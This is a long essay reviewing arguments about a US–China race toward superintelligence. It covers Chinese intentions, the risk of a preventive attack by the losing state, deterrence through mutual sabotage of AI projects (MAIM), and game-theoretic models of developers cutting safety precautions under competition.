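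These sources overlap a good deal, since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote several of them and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work. Rendall and colleagues add that some American companies profit from the story, and compare this with earlier cases in which groups with special access to information exaggerated a foreign threat. In their 2025 review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks found the same complaint. The profit motive is a good reason to check what the companies say, but it doesn't show that their claims are false.

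Public documents are also limited evidence. A government with a secret superintelligence programme would not describe it in an industrial strategy, and Rendall and colleagues are careful to say that China doesn't appear to be racing "at any rate in public". The absence of centralised computing power is more persuasive because it would be harder to fake, though a state could run a programme through a few large companies without moving their data centres.

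### Signs of a Chinese push for superintelligence

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told its annual cloud conference that AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate goal was superintelligence able to improve itself. He presented a three-stage roadmap in which AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally surpasses them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

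The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI. Transformer replies that Chinese companies invest far less than American ones, noting that Zhipu has raised roughly $2 billion while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is fair for a start-up, but Alibaba spends much more. Its budget is still far smaller than the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres, but it is enough for a serious attempt.

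The Chinese state has shown some interest too. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo called for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks. This was more than a year before Aschenbrenner's essays and the commission's recommendation, so neither can have caused it. Beijing has had a state-backed institute for general AI since 2020. The government set up a semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024 and an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in 2025. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should mobilise national resources to become self-reliant in AI.

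None of this shows that the government wants a decisive advantage. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and officials may be thinking of a technology with many uses. China needs chips for almost any use of AI, and Xi emphasised applications in the same speech. Zhu Songchun, the head of the Beijing institute, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks an AI must be able to interact with the physical world. Mateusz wrote in 2025 that the party had not clearly said whether it would pursue a decisive AI, and that it treated AI as one priority among many.

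Official reactions in 2026 are also ambiguous. When Amodei proposed in September that the industry slow down while Washington tightened controls on China, Beijing called the plan a Cold War script. Evidently Chinese officials will treat even a proposal for restraint as hostile if it is also meant to widen the American lead. This reaction supports the second step of the argument about publicity, but not the third, since objecting to a plan is much easier than starting a superintelligence programme.

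Both countries should also be judged by the same standard. If "racing" means a state programme to build superintelligence for military dominance, neither country is known to have one. If it means that large companies openly pursue superintelligence while the government helps with energy, chips and money, both countries are racing, and the United States is spending far more. Advocates of the race often judge China by its companies' ambitions, while critics judge it by its government's plans. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether AGI is a finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage. This position seems more defensible.

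### Whether China would race anyway

An advocate can accept all of this and reply that China will race eventually, whatever Americans say. If superintelligence really is decisive, Chinese leaders will have their own reasons to want it once they understand it, and they can learn about it by watching AI progress. In 2017, a Google program defeated the Go champion Ke Jie, which the Chinese investor and author Kai-Fu Lee called China's "Sputnik moment". The State Council's plan followed two months later, though Google had made no claim to military superiority.

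China's present restraint may also reflect a shortage of chips. Transformer quotes Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI, who says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. This helps explain why China has concentrated on adoption, but it weakens the case that China doesn't want superintelligence. Until China gets more chips, it is hard to tell whether its government has chosen not to race or lacks the means to.

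China reacts to American actions as well as to speeches. According to Phenomenal World (2025), restrictions on chip exports are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Both accounts support the idea that China responds to pressure. But it has mainly responded by seeking independence from American suppliers, which a country can want without also wanting to dominate the world.

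There is some direct evidence that the rhetoric affects debate inside China. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American action plan, whose opening line describes a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Transformer reported the remark, citing the researcher Samm Sacks, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. It is a single remark, but it shows how announcing a race could weaken the people on the other side who favour restraint.

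If China launched a crash programme after the United States declared a race, advocates of racing would say they had been right, and critics would say the declaration had caused it. The launch alone could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how likely China was to race without the declaration, and nobody can observe that directly. As an invented example, suppose China had a 60% chance of launching a programme after the declaration. If the chance without it was 20%, the declaration would account for two-thirds of the risk. If the chance without it was 50%, the declaration would account for only one-sixth.

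Other evidence could help to separate them:

| Evidence | China would race anyway | China is mainly responding |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when China gets more advanced chips | The state directs them to a few developers of frontier models | They spread across many companies and industries |
| When Chinese policy changes | Soon after advances in AI, including Chinese ones | Soon after American announcements and restrictions |
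| Reasons that officials give in private | The power that superintelligence would bring | The need to keep the United States from getting it alone |
| What happens if the United States verifiably holds back | The Chinese programme continues at the same pace | China slows down or accepts inspections |

Chips may provide the earliest test, because the United States has begun to allow some sales of the H200. The timing of policy changes is harder to interpret, because the line about general AI in the 2026 Five-Year Plan followed both the American declarations and three years of rapid progress in AI. Records of officials' private reasons would be the most informative evidence, but outsiders may not see them for decades. The last test requires the United States to hold back first, which advocates of racing consider too dangerous.

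Jervis had described this kind of disagreement in an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Firmness may stop a rival that is determined to expand, while concessions encourage it. But if the rival is mainly afraid, firmness makes it more afraid and more dangerous. A government that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces can make either mistake.

If Washington stopped its AI research and China then raced, the United States could lose its lead. If Washington only stopped saying that it sought dominance, it would keep its chips, researchers and companies, and would mainly give up a useful argument for budgets and deregulation. The uncertainty about China is therefore a much stronger reason to change what American leaders say than to stop the research. The 20% chance of a Chinese superintelligence in Katzke and Futerman's example also depends partly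 on what the United States does, so announcing a race in response to that risk may increase it.

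## Preventive attack by the state that is losing

A state that expects to lose the race to superintelligence may try to stop the leader by force. Most writers assume that the United States is ahead and China is the potential attacker. Delaney suggests that Russia might be more tempted, because it has little hope of building a competitive system itself. Katzke and Futerman see the risk of an attack as the first barrier to winning a race, one that exists even if both governments would prefer peace.

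### Why the leader's promises are not enough

James Fearon described the underlying problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars are destructive, so two governments that can foresee how a war would end should both prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. But agreement is difficult when one of them is growing stronger. The rising state can promise to keep to today's terms, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand better ones. The other state may therefore fight while it still has a chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that large and rapid shifts in power cause this problem. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can make enough concessions along the way to keep the peace.

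A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose everything the two states might fight over is worth 1. The declining state could secure a share *p* of it by fighting today, but only a smaller share *q* by fighting later. A war costs the declining state *c* and the rising state *d*. Fighting today is therefore worth *p* − *c* to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will later concede *q* + *d* at most, because it would rather fight than give up more. The declining state does better by fighting today if *p* − *c* is greater than *q* + *d*, or:

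*p* − *q* > *c* + *d*

The left side is the loss of bargaining position, and the right side is the two states' combined losses from a war. If the declining state could secure half of the stakes today but only a fifth later, its share would fall by 0.3. It would fight if each side would lose 0.1 in a war, but not if each would lose 0.2. War can happen this way even if neither government misunderstands the other.

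### The calculation for two nuclear powers

Nuclear war would be so destructive that a state would almost never gain by starting one deliberately. Katzke and Futerman accept that full-scale American retaliation would be as bad for China as an American superintelligence. But they think China might expect a limited attack not to escalate, because the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war. China could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and having these milder options may make an attack more likely.

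An invented example shows what China would have to believe to attack. Everything that China could lose to a dominant United States counts as 1. China would lose 0.9 if the United States gained a decisive advantage and 0.2 if it gained an ordinary lead. Each side would lose 0.05 from a limited attack, and a further 2 from a nuclear war, because it would kill tens of millions of people. If the chance of escalation to nuclear war is *e*, the two sides' combined expected loss from an attack is 0.1 + 4*e*.

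| What China expects | Expected loss that an attack prevents | Highest risk of nuclear war at which an attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary American lead, and an attack that is certain to work | 0.20 | 2.5% |
| A decisive American advantage, and an attack that is certain to work | 0.90 | 20% |
| A 60% chance of a decisive advantage, and an attack with a 70% chance of working | 0.38 | 7% |
| A 60% chance of a decisive advantage, and an attack with a 30% chance of working | 0.16 | Under 2% |

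A preventive attack makes sense for China only if losing the race would mean a nearly total loss, China sees that loss coming in time, and force can prevent it. Doubt about any of these conditions quickly lowers the risk that China should accept.

The danger may be greater than in the example, where a later war would harm the United States as much as a war today, so China could still bargain by threatening war. If superintelligence defeated China's nuclear deterrent, that threat would disappear, and China would have only the harm to itself to weigh against the loss. Facing a certain loss of 0.9, it would then accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 42.5%.

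*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers similar factors. A version of the study from the research organisation RAND, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), lists four: the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. In the example, the last factor would halve the expected loss if China saw only an even chance that the United States would exploit its advantage. Burdette and Demelash find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect this to happen quickly and the first state's advantage to last. Advocates of racing hold all of these beliefs.

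China would also have to recognise the danger at the right time. Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion that took several months or a few years would be slow enough to detect and fast enough to be alarming. A faster one could be over before China reacted, while a slower one might let China keep up. He points out that spies can report what an American system does today, but not what it will make possible. Chinese leaders who share their advisers' doubts about current methods might dismiss accurate reports.

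### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme, and a few have done it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Governments were more cautious when they expected an attack to have serious consequences. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities and proposed joint action to the Soviet Union, which showed no interest. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Five years later, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear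 sites, but the Soviet Union did not carry one out. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but it feared a war that would devastate South Korea and instead negotiated a freeze of North Korea's nuclear programme.

This record matches the inequality in that governments attacked when they expected little retaliation. But when they held back, they could also tolerate the result. The United States and the Soviet Union could still deter China after it got the bomb. No nuclear power has ever believed that a rival was about to make its deterrent useless. The record therefore suggests that states tolerate large shifts in power, but it can't show how they would respond to a nearly total one.

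Rendall and colleagues offer the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as evidence that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The Soviet missiles in Cuba would not have given Moscow such an advantage, so the case shows that a government can take that risk over a smaller threat. Kennedy also looked for a milder response than an attack. He chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that several advisers wanted, and he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. He could negotiate because he knew from aerial photographs what the Soviet Union had and when it would be ready, whereas China could not learn from photographs how close an American laboratory was to superintelligence.

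Limited fighting between nuclear powers does not always escalate. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025 before agreeing to a ceasefire. A Chinese leader could take some encouragement from this, but neither country was trying to prevent the other from gaining permanent dominance. The United States might fight harder to protect a project it believed would decide its future.

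The attacks on nuclear programmes also had mixed results. After the 1981 attack, Iraq started a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, which ended only with its defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed. An attack on American data centres would be more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it, because the United States could rebuild and its researchers would still know what they had learned. The delay might be enough for China to catch up. If it wasn't, China would have to decide again whether to attack, and the United States would be angrier and better defended.

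### Three ways to avoid an attack

Katzke and Futerman reject three reasons to think the United States could build superintelligence without provoking an attack: China might not understand what superintelligence could do, the United States might hide its progress, or China might expect to win the race itself.

One objection is that China would not be racing if it were unaware of superintelligence. An American strategist could reply that China might become aware later, so the United States should build a lead before then. But China might become aware only when the American project was almost finished, and would then have to decide very quickly whether to attack.

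A project of this size would be hard to hide, but the United States could probably hide how well its systems work. Hiding this might make matters worse, because China's leaders would know about the project but not how much time they had left. If they assumed the worst, they might attack too early.

China could expect to win only if the race were dangerously close, but it might refrain from attacking even if it only expected to finish soon after the United States. Delaney lists this as a reason why China may never attack. If AI improves fairly slowly, or if China can keep stealing the best models, it may judge that no American lead will be large enough to threaten it. Only someone who doubts that the first superintelligence would be decisive can make this argument, so it doesn't help the advocates whom Katzke and Futerman are addressing.

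The three possibilities do not cover every case. China might understand superintelligence, see the American project and expect to lose, but still not attack because it thought an attack would fail or harm China too much. A state that put its survival first would not start a war more dangerous to it than the American project.

Instead of attacking, the losing state could take the precautions that Goldstein and Salib describe, such as automating nuclear retaliation. These are less provocative but carry their own risk of accidental war. The losing state might also rush to release its own unfinished and unsafe system before the leader could release one, a kind of pre-emption that the Lowy Institute describes.

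Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma over espionage, in which theft erases the American lead but preventing theft invites an attack. This also follows from the inequality. Successful spying raises *q*, the share that China can expect to keep later, so China would prevent a smaller loss by attacking. Better security at American laboratories therefore makes the lead more valuable but also gives China more reason to attack.

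The dilemma would be less severe if a government could show how far its project had progressed without letting anyone copy it. For example, it could publish test results while guarding the model's weights. This would reassure China only if the results were modest and China believed they were complete. Evidence of an intelligence explosion would alarm China.

### What war games can show

Katzke and Futerman support their argument with a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. It draws on the experience of those who ran 43 sessions, over four years, of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies while AI becomes more powerful. According to Katzke and Futerman, the teams that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues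 expect a state in that position to "feel justified in launching such attacks" if no treaty protects its autonomy after another state deploys the technology. Players also made international agreements, though these were not always robust.

A game like this can reveal reasoning that its designers did not expect, but it can't show how often real governments would reason the same way. The game's premise is that AI will transform the world, which real leaders may doubt, and the players don't risk losing their own cities. The conclusions also come from what the organisers noticed, and no comparison group played under different assumptions.

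*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. The exercises concerned American policy in general, not an attack by a losing state, but they support Burdette and Demelash's view that much depends on what leaders believe about the technology.

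### Deterring a race with the threat of sabotage

Some strategists hope the threat of attack could prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict that any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

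Their reasoning starts from the same fear as Katzke and Futerman's. If a rival builds superintelligence, other states are at its mercy if it keeps control and in danger if it doesn't, so they have reason to disable the project either way. These states could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack the data centres if nothing else worked. A government that foresees this has little reason to pay for a project it could not finish.

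*Superintelligence Strategy* presents this as a description of a situation that may soon exist, not as a call for attacks. It argues that states already have the means to sabotage AI projects, and it proposes ways to make the resulting deterrence stable. It combines deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to remain economically competitive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count this strategy as racing, because it would slow both sides.

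Delaney separates the question of whether sabotage will restrain the United States from whether people should want it to. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he estimates a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

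The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China seriously disrupts American AI and the United States does not back down. The disruption could consist entirely of cyberattacks, so this estimate is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely. But a 17% chance is high enough to worry a government that relies on sabotage to keep the peace.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

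The proposal attracted several critiques in 2025. Peter Wildeford and Delaney published *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for changes that would let the proposal meet the conditions for deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined it for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their main objections and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

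One problem for the losing state is deciding when to attack, because AI progress is gradual and includes no single event like a missile launch. Delaney notes that the United States could keep adding chips without ever adding enough at once to justify an attack. Rapid self-improvement would probably have no clear starting date either, which would make it hard to use as a threshold. Mazarr adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.

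Defenders can reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact limit, because a government that is unsure where the limit is may stay well away from it. China could also begin with minor sabotage, which would warn the United States that it was getting close to the limit. This is plausible in a slow race, but in a fast one China might still be trying minor sabotage when it became too late for a serious attack to succeed.

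Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney counters that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places, and that protecting or moving it would take time and money. Both may be right, since disrupting one leading project for six months is much easier than disabling a country's whole AI industry. But a six-month delay would matter only if China were close behind or could use the time to negotiate.

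The threat may also be hard to believe. The Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland are built for nuclear warheads, so the United States could not be sure that an approaching missile carried a conventional one. An attack on data centres could therefore bring nuclear retaliation before it had destroyed anything. Mazarr also points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. That possibility would give states an incentive to race faster, which the threat is supposed to prevent.

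His most serious objection is that the threat would make a crisis more dangerous. Each government would search the other's AI programme for signs of a breakthrough and fear acting too late. Mazarr quotes a warning by Rehman and colleagues of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Peace then depended on both sides being able to survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither had to hurry, whereas under MAIM it would depend on each side's ability and willingness to strike first.

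These are good objections to a policy of relying on sabotage, but China can attempt sabotage whether or not anyone adopts that policy. The objections also weaken part of the case against racing. If attacks on AI projects are ineffective and hard to time, a rational losing state is less likely to attempt them, and Katzke and Futerman's first barrier is lower than they suggest. A critic of the race can't easily argue both that sabotage is too weak to deter anyone and that racing is likely to result in a preventive attack. The remaining danger would come mostly from leaders who overestimate what an attack can achieve or are too frightened to care.

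### Protecting the projects

A government can make an attack less attractive by making it less likely to work. The RAND study quoted by Clark recommends that the United States spread its computing power over many protected data centres, with spare capacity, so that destroying a few would not stop US progress. If this cut the attack's chance of success from 70% to 30% in the invented example above, the highest risk of nuclear war that China should accept would fall from 7% to under 2%.

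Mazarr bases a strategy on such resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would monitor each other closely. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and would prepare its infrastructure and public services for attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a long series of steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would leave one side helpless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related proposal that aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it.

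In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller discusses how a government might avert a preventive attack by protecting its projects, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring the rival, for example by sharing technology. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know who did it. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could lead to an attack.

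Protecting AI projects takes years, which gives a rival that plans to attack a reason to do so before the work is finished. Protection also rules out the milder forms of attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only a missile attack could stop them, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. Someone who expects sabotage to restrain a reckless project might therefore want it to stay somewhat vulnerable. Delaney suggests that a person with this view would build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

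Resilience is safest if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually. If it arrives suddenly and is decisive, well-protected data centres would help prevent a war but would also ensure that nobody could stop the winner, so China would have no reason to find them reassuring.

### The leader's own reason to attack

The commitment problem also applies to a state that is ahead but expects its rival to catch up. Burdette and Demelash find that war is unlikely overall, but that a preventive attack is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

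The inequality suggests some reasons for this. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works, so it doesn't have to guess whether the advantage is real. It also knows the advantage will shrink when the rival builds its own system. And if AGI has improved its weapons and defences, it may expect to lose less by attacking. Goldstein and Salib similarly note that a country with AGI might be tempted to attack before its rivals had it.

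This gives the losing state another reason to worry. Even if the winner has no intention of attacking now, the losing state may expect it to attack later, and might attack first because it expects war anyway. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, but that monopoly never came close to removing the risks of an attack. If China's deterrent survived the arrival of AGI, those risks would still restrain an American leader.

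### Whether a faster race would be safer

In her chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could make war less likely. She thinks the dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals can do or intend to do. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

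She also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would affect a rival, and warn leaders about consequences they had overlooked. Governments and companies could keep their own systems but agree on common methods for testing such forecasts. If rivals' systems made similar predictions about how a crisis would develop, she argues, their leaders would be less likely to stumble into a war.

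Kreps makes this argument for rapid development that other states can observe. She assumes that governments can roughly judge the capability of their rivals' systems from published tests and computing power, without seeing the code. A secret race for a decisive advantage would not meet her conditions. She admits that a state may be at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress and its rival does not. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so her proposal would shorten a long period of uncertainty. If superintelligence is only a few years away, governments may have too little time to agree on any common methods.

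Better information would also solve only part of the problem. Fearon's 1995 article treats uncertainty and the inability to make binding promises as separate causes of war, and Kreps's proposal addresses uncertainty. The inequality would still hold if both governments could see clearly that the United States would soon dominate China. More accurate forecasts would only make China more certain that it would lose. Faster progress would leave less time for the gradual concessions that can keep the peace when power shifts slowly.

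Clark sees a similar difficulty for government advisers. Convincing leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power may make an attack more likely, but if advisers say nothing, leaders will be unprepared. Clearer information helps most when it shows that AI is progressing gradually and that rivals can keep up. Kreps's argument is therefore more reassuring about ordinary competition in AI than about a race for a decisive advantage.

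The speed of the race also affects how long an attack remains possible. A very fast project might succeed before China could organise a response, so an American government might see speed as protection. But China might anticipate this and act at the first sign of acceleration, without waiting for better evidence.

### Taiwan

China could disrupt American AI without attacking American territory by blockading or invading Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that American companies use to train AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen tensions over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

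A blockade would slow the construction of new data centres, but it would not halt a system that was already improving itself, because American companies would keep the chips they already had. For a blockade to have much effect, China would have to impose it a year or more before the decisive moment, when the evidence would be weaker. The blockade would also deprive China of chips and trade, though US export controls have reduced that loss because they already keep China from buying the most advanced chips.

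China claimed Taiwan long before the competition over AI began, and its leaders might attack for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The race would give them one more reason, and it might also make the United States more determined to defend the island.

A war over Taiwan could in turn lead to attacks on AI projects. Delaney thinks strikes on American data centres would seem less extreme if the United States and China were already fighting. If such a strike carried a 10% risk of nuclear war in peacetime, that would be more than the 7% China should accept in the example with a 70% chance of success. But if the two countries were in a war that already carried a 10% risk, and the strike raised it to 13%, China would weigh only the additional three percentage points against the chance to stop the American project.

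## Competitive pressure and cuts to safety

A developer that fears losing a race may skip precautions to save time, so the race can end badly even if nobody interrupts it by force. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to shift money and researchers from controlling AI systems to making them more capable. A simple mathematical model shows how the amount of safety a developer would give up depends partly on how close its rivals are and how much it fears their success.

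### A model in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

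Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team. The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins with an AI that works
- 1 − *e* for a team whose rival wins with an AI that works
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. People who think coming second to China in superintelligence would be intolerable are assuming an enmity close to 1.

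The value of *µ* determines how much ability counts compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in ability that skipping precautions seldom changes who wins. If *µ* is close to 0, the team that takes the most risk wins, so the teams take almost no precautions.

To find out what the teams would choose, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. All the teams might prefer that everyone took more care, but a team that did so alone would be more likely to lose the race.

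### What the teams know about each other

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. With two teams, the safety levels are as follows, with a maximum of 1 in each case:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose *µ* ÷ 2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x* ÷ (1 + *e*).
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses *d* ÷ *e*, where *d* is its lead in capability.

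Suppose *µ* is 1.5 and enmity is 1. If the teams know neither capability, they choose a safety level of 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. If each team knows only its own capability, the more capable team wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible leads, is 52%.

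The table gives the chance of disaster for these teams and for three variations, each of which changes one number.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *µ* = 1.5, enmity 1 | Enmity of 0.5 | *µ* = 4 | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 33% | 8% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 30% | 23% | 75% |

These percentages show which way each change pushes the risk, but they are not forecasts, since nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for a real race. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, as does a larger role for ability. More teams usually increase it, except when *µ* is high and teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

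Knowing a rival's position can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose the leading team has a capability of 1.2, the follower has 0.9, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.7. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and it prefers the resulting chance of success, almost 20%, to losing. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.9. The follower could match that only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If it had known only its own capability, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would have been 40%.

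When the gap is wide, the same knowledge makes the race safer. If the follower's capability is only 0.2, a leader that knows this can choose complete safety. A leader that doesn't know it still chooses a safety level of 0.6, because its rival might be stronger.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams had almost no information, because the teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test results and can try each other's products within hours of release. In the 2013 model, knowing more about each other makes a hostile race between similar teams more dangerous.

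### When luck can decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score is certain to win. Real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same payoffs but let the team with the lower score sometimes win. They apply their model to two states that are competing to build a dangerous military technology. If one state's score is higher by *k*, its chance of winning is:

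1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*mk*))

The parameter *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that scores 0.2 higher than its rival has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5, and 98% if *m* is 20.

States have less reason to cut safety when doing so only slightly improves their chance of winning. Suppose two states are equally capable, both know it, and enmity is 1. Given their payoffs, both choose a safety level of 2 ÷ *m*, or complete safety if *m* is below 2. The chance of disaster is zero when *m* is 2, 60% when it is 5 and 80% when it is 10.

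This changes the earlier conclusion about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one simulation, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the two are equally risky when *m* is about 6. At lower values of *m*, public knowledge is safer because close rivals have less reason to cut corners, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop trying to catch up. It is still at least as safe for states to know no one's capability as to know only their own.

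Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, when researchers know what works. They give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. As the estimates narrowed, the United States became more secretive and spent far more on the project.

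They also say that the Manhattan Project put speed before safety, because it went ahead with the first nuclear test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that such a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the project's scientists had investigated this danger and found it very unlikely, so the episode is also an example of a project checking for the worst possible accident despite being in a race.

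Another of their examples is the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated how many missiles his country had, and the US Air Force expected it to have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This is good evidence that false beliefs about a rival can speed up a race, but weaker evidence about safety, since the United States mainly built more missiles.

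States' beliefs about whether AGI would be decisive affect their choices even if those beliefs are wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could therefore add to the danger. In 2023 they gave excitement about large language models as an example, citing experts who thought human-level AI was still decades away. Many forecasts now put it much sooner. The model implies that a race has become more dangerous if those forecasts are right, but governments that believe them may cut safety even if the forecasts are wrong.

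The model can also allow for accidents by the losing side. If both states run dangerous tests, the risk rises, partly because the follower tends to be less careful. Each state also benefits less from its own precautions when the other's carelessness can still cause a disaster. This version seems closer to AI development, where a company in second or third place can also lose control of a system.

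### Whether safety slows a developer down

Both models assume that a team gives up the same amount of progress for each unit of safety. Some trade-off is plausible, since a company that spends two months testing a finished model can't sell it during that time, and chips used for safety research aren't available for training. Rendall and colleagues write that it is faster and easier to develop AGI without regard for its safety. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. He expects the consequences to grow from flawed consumer products to catastrophic security failures.

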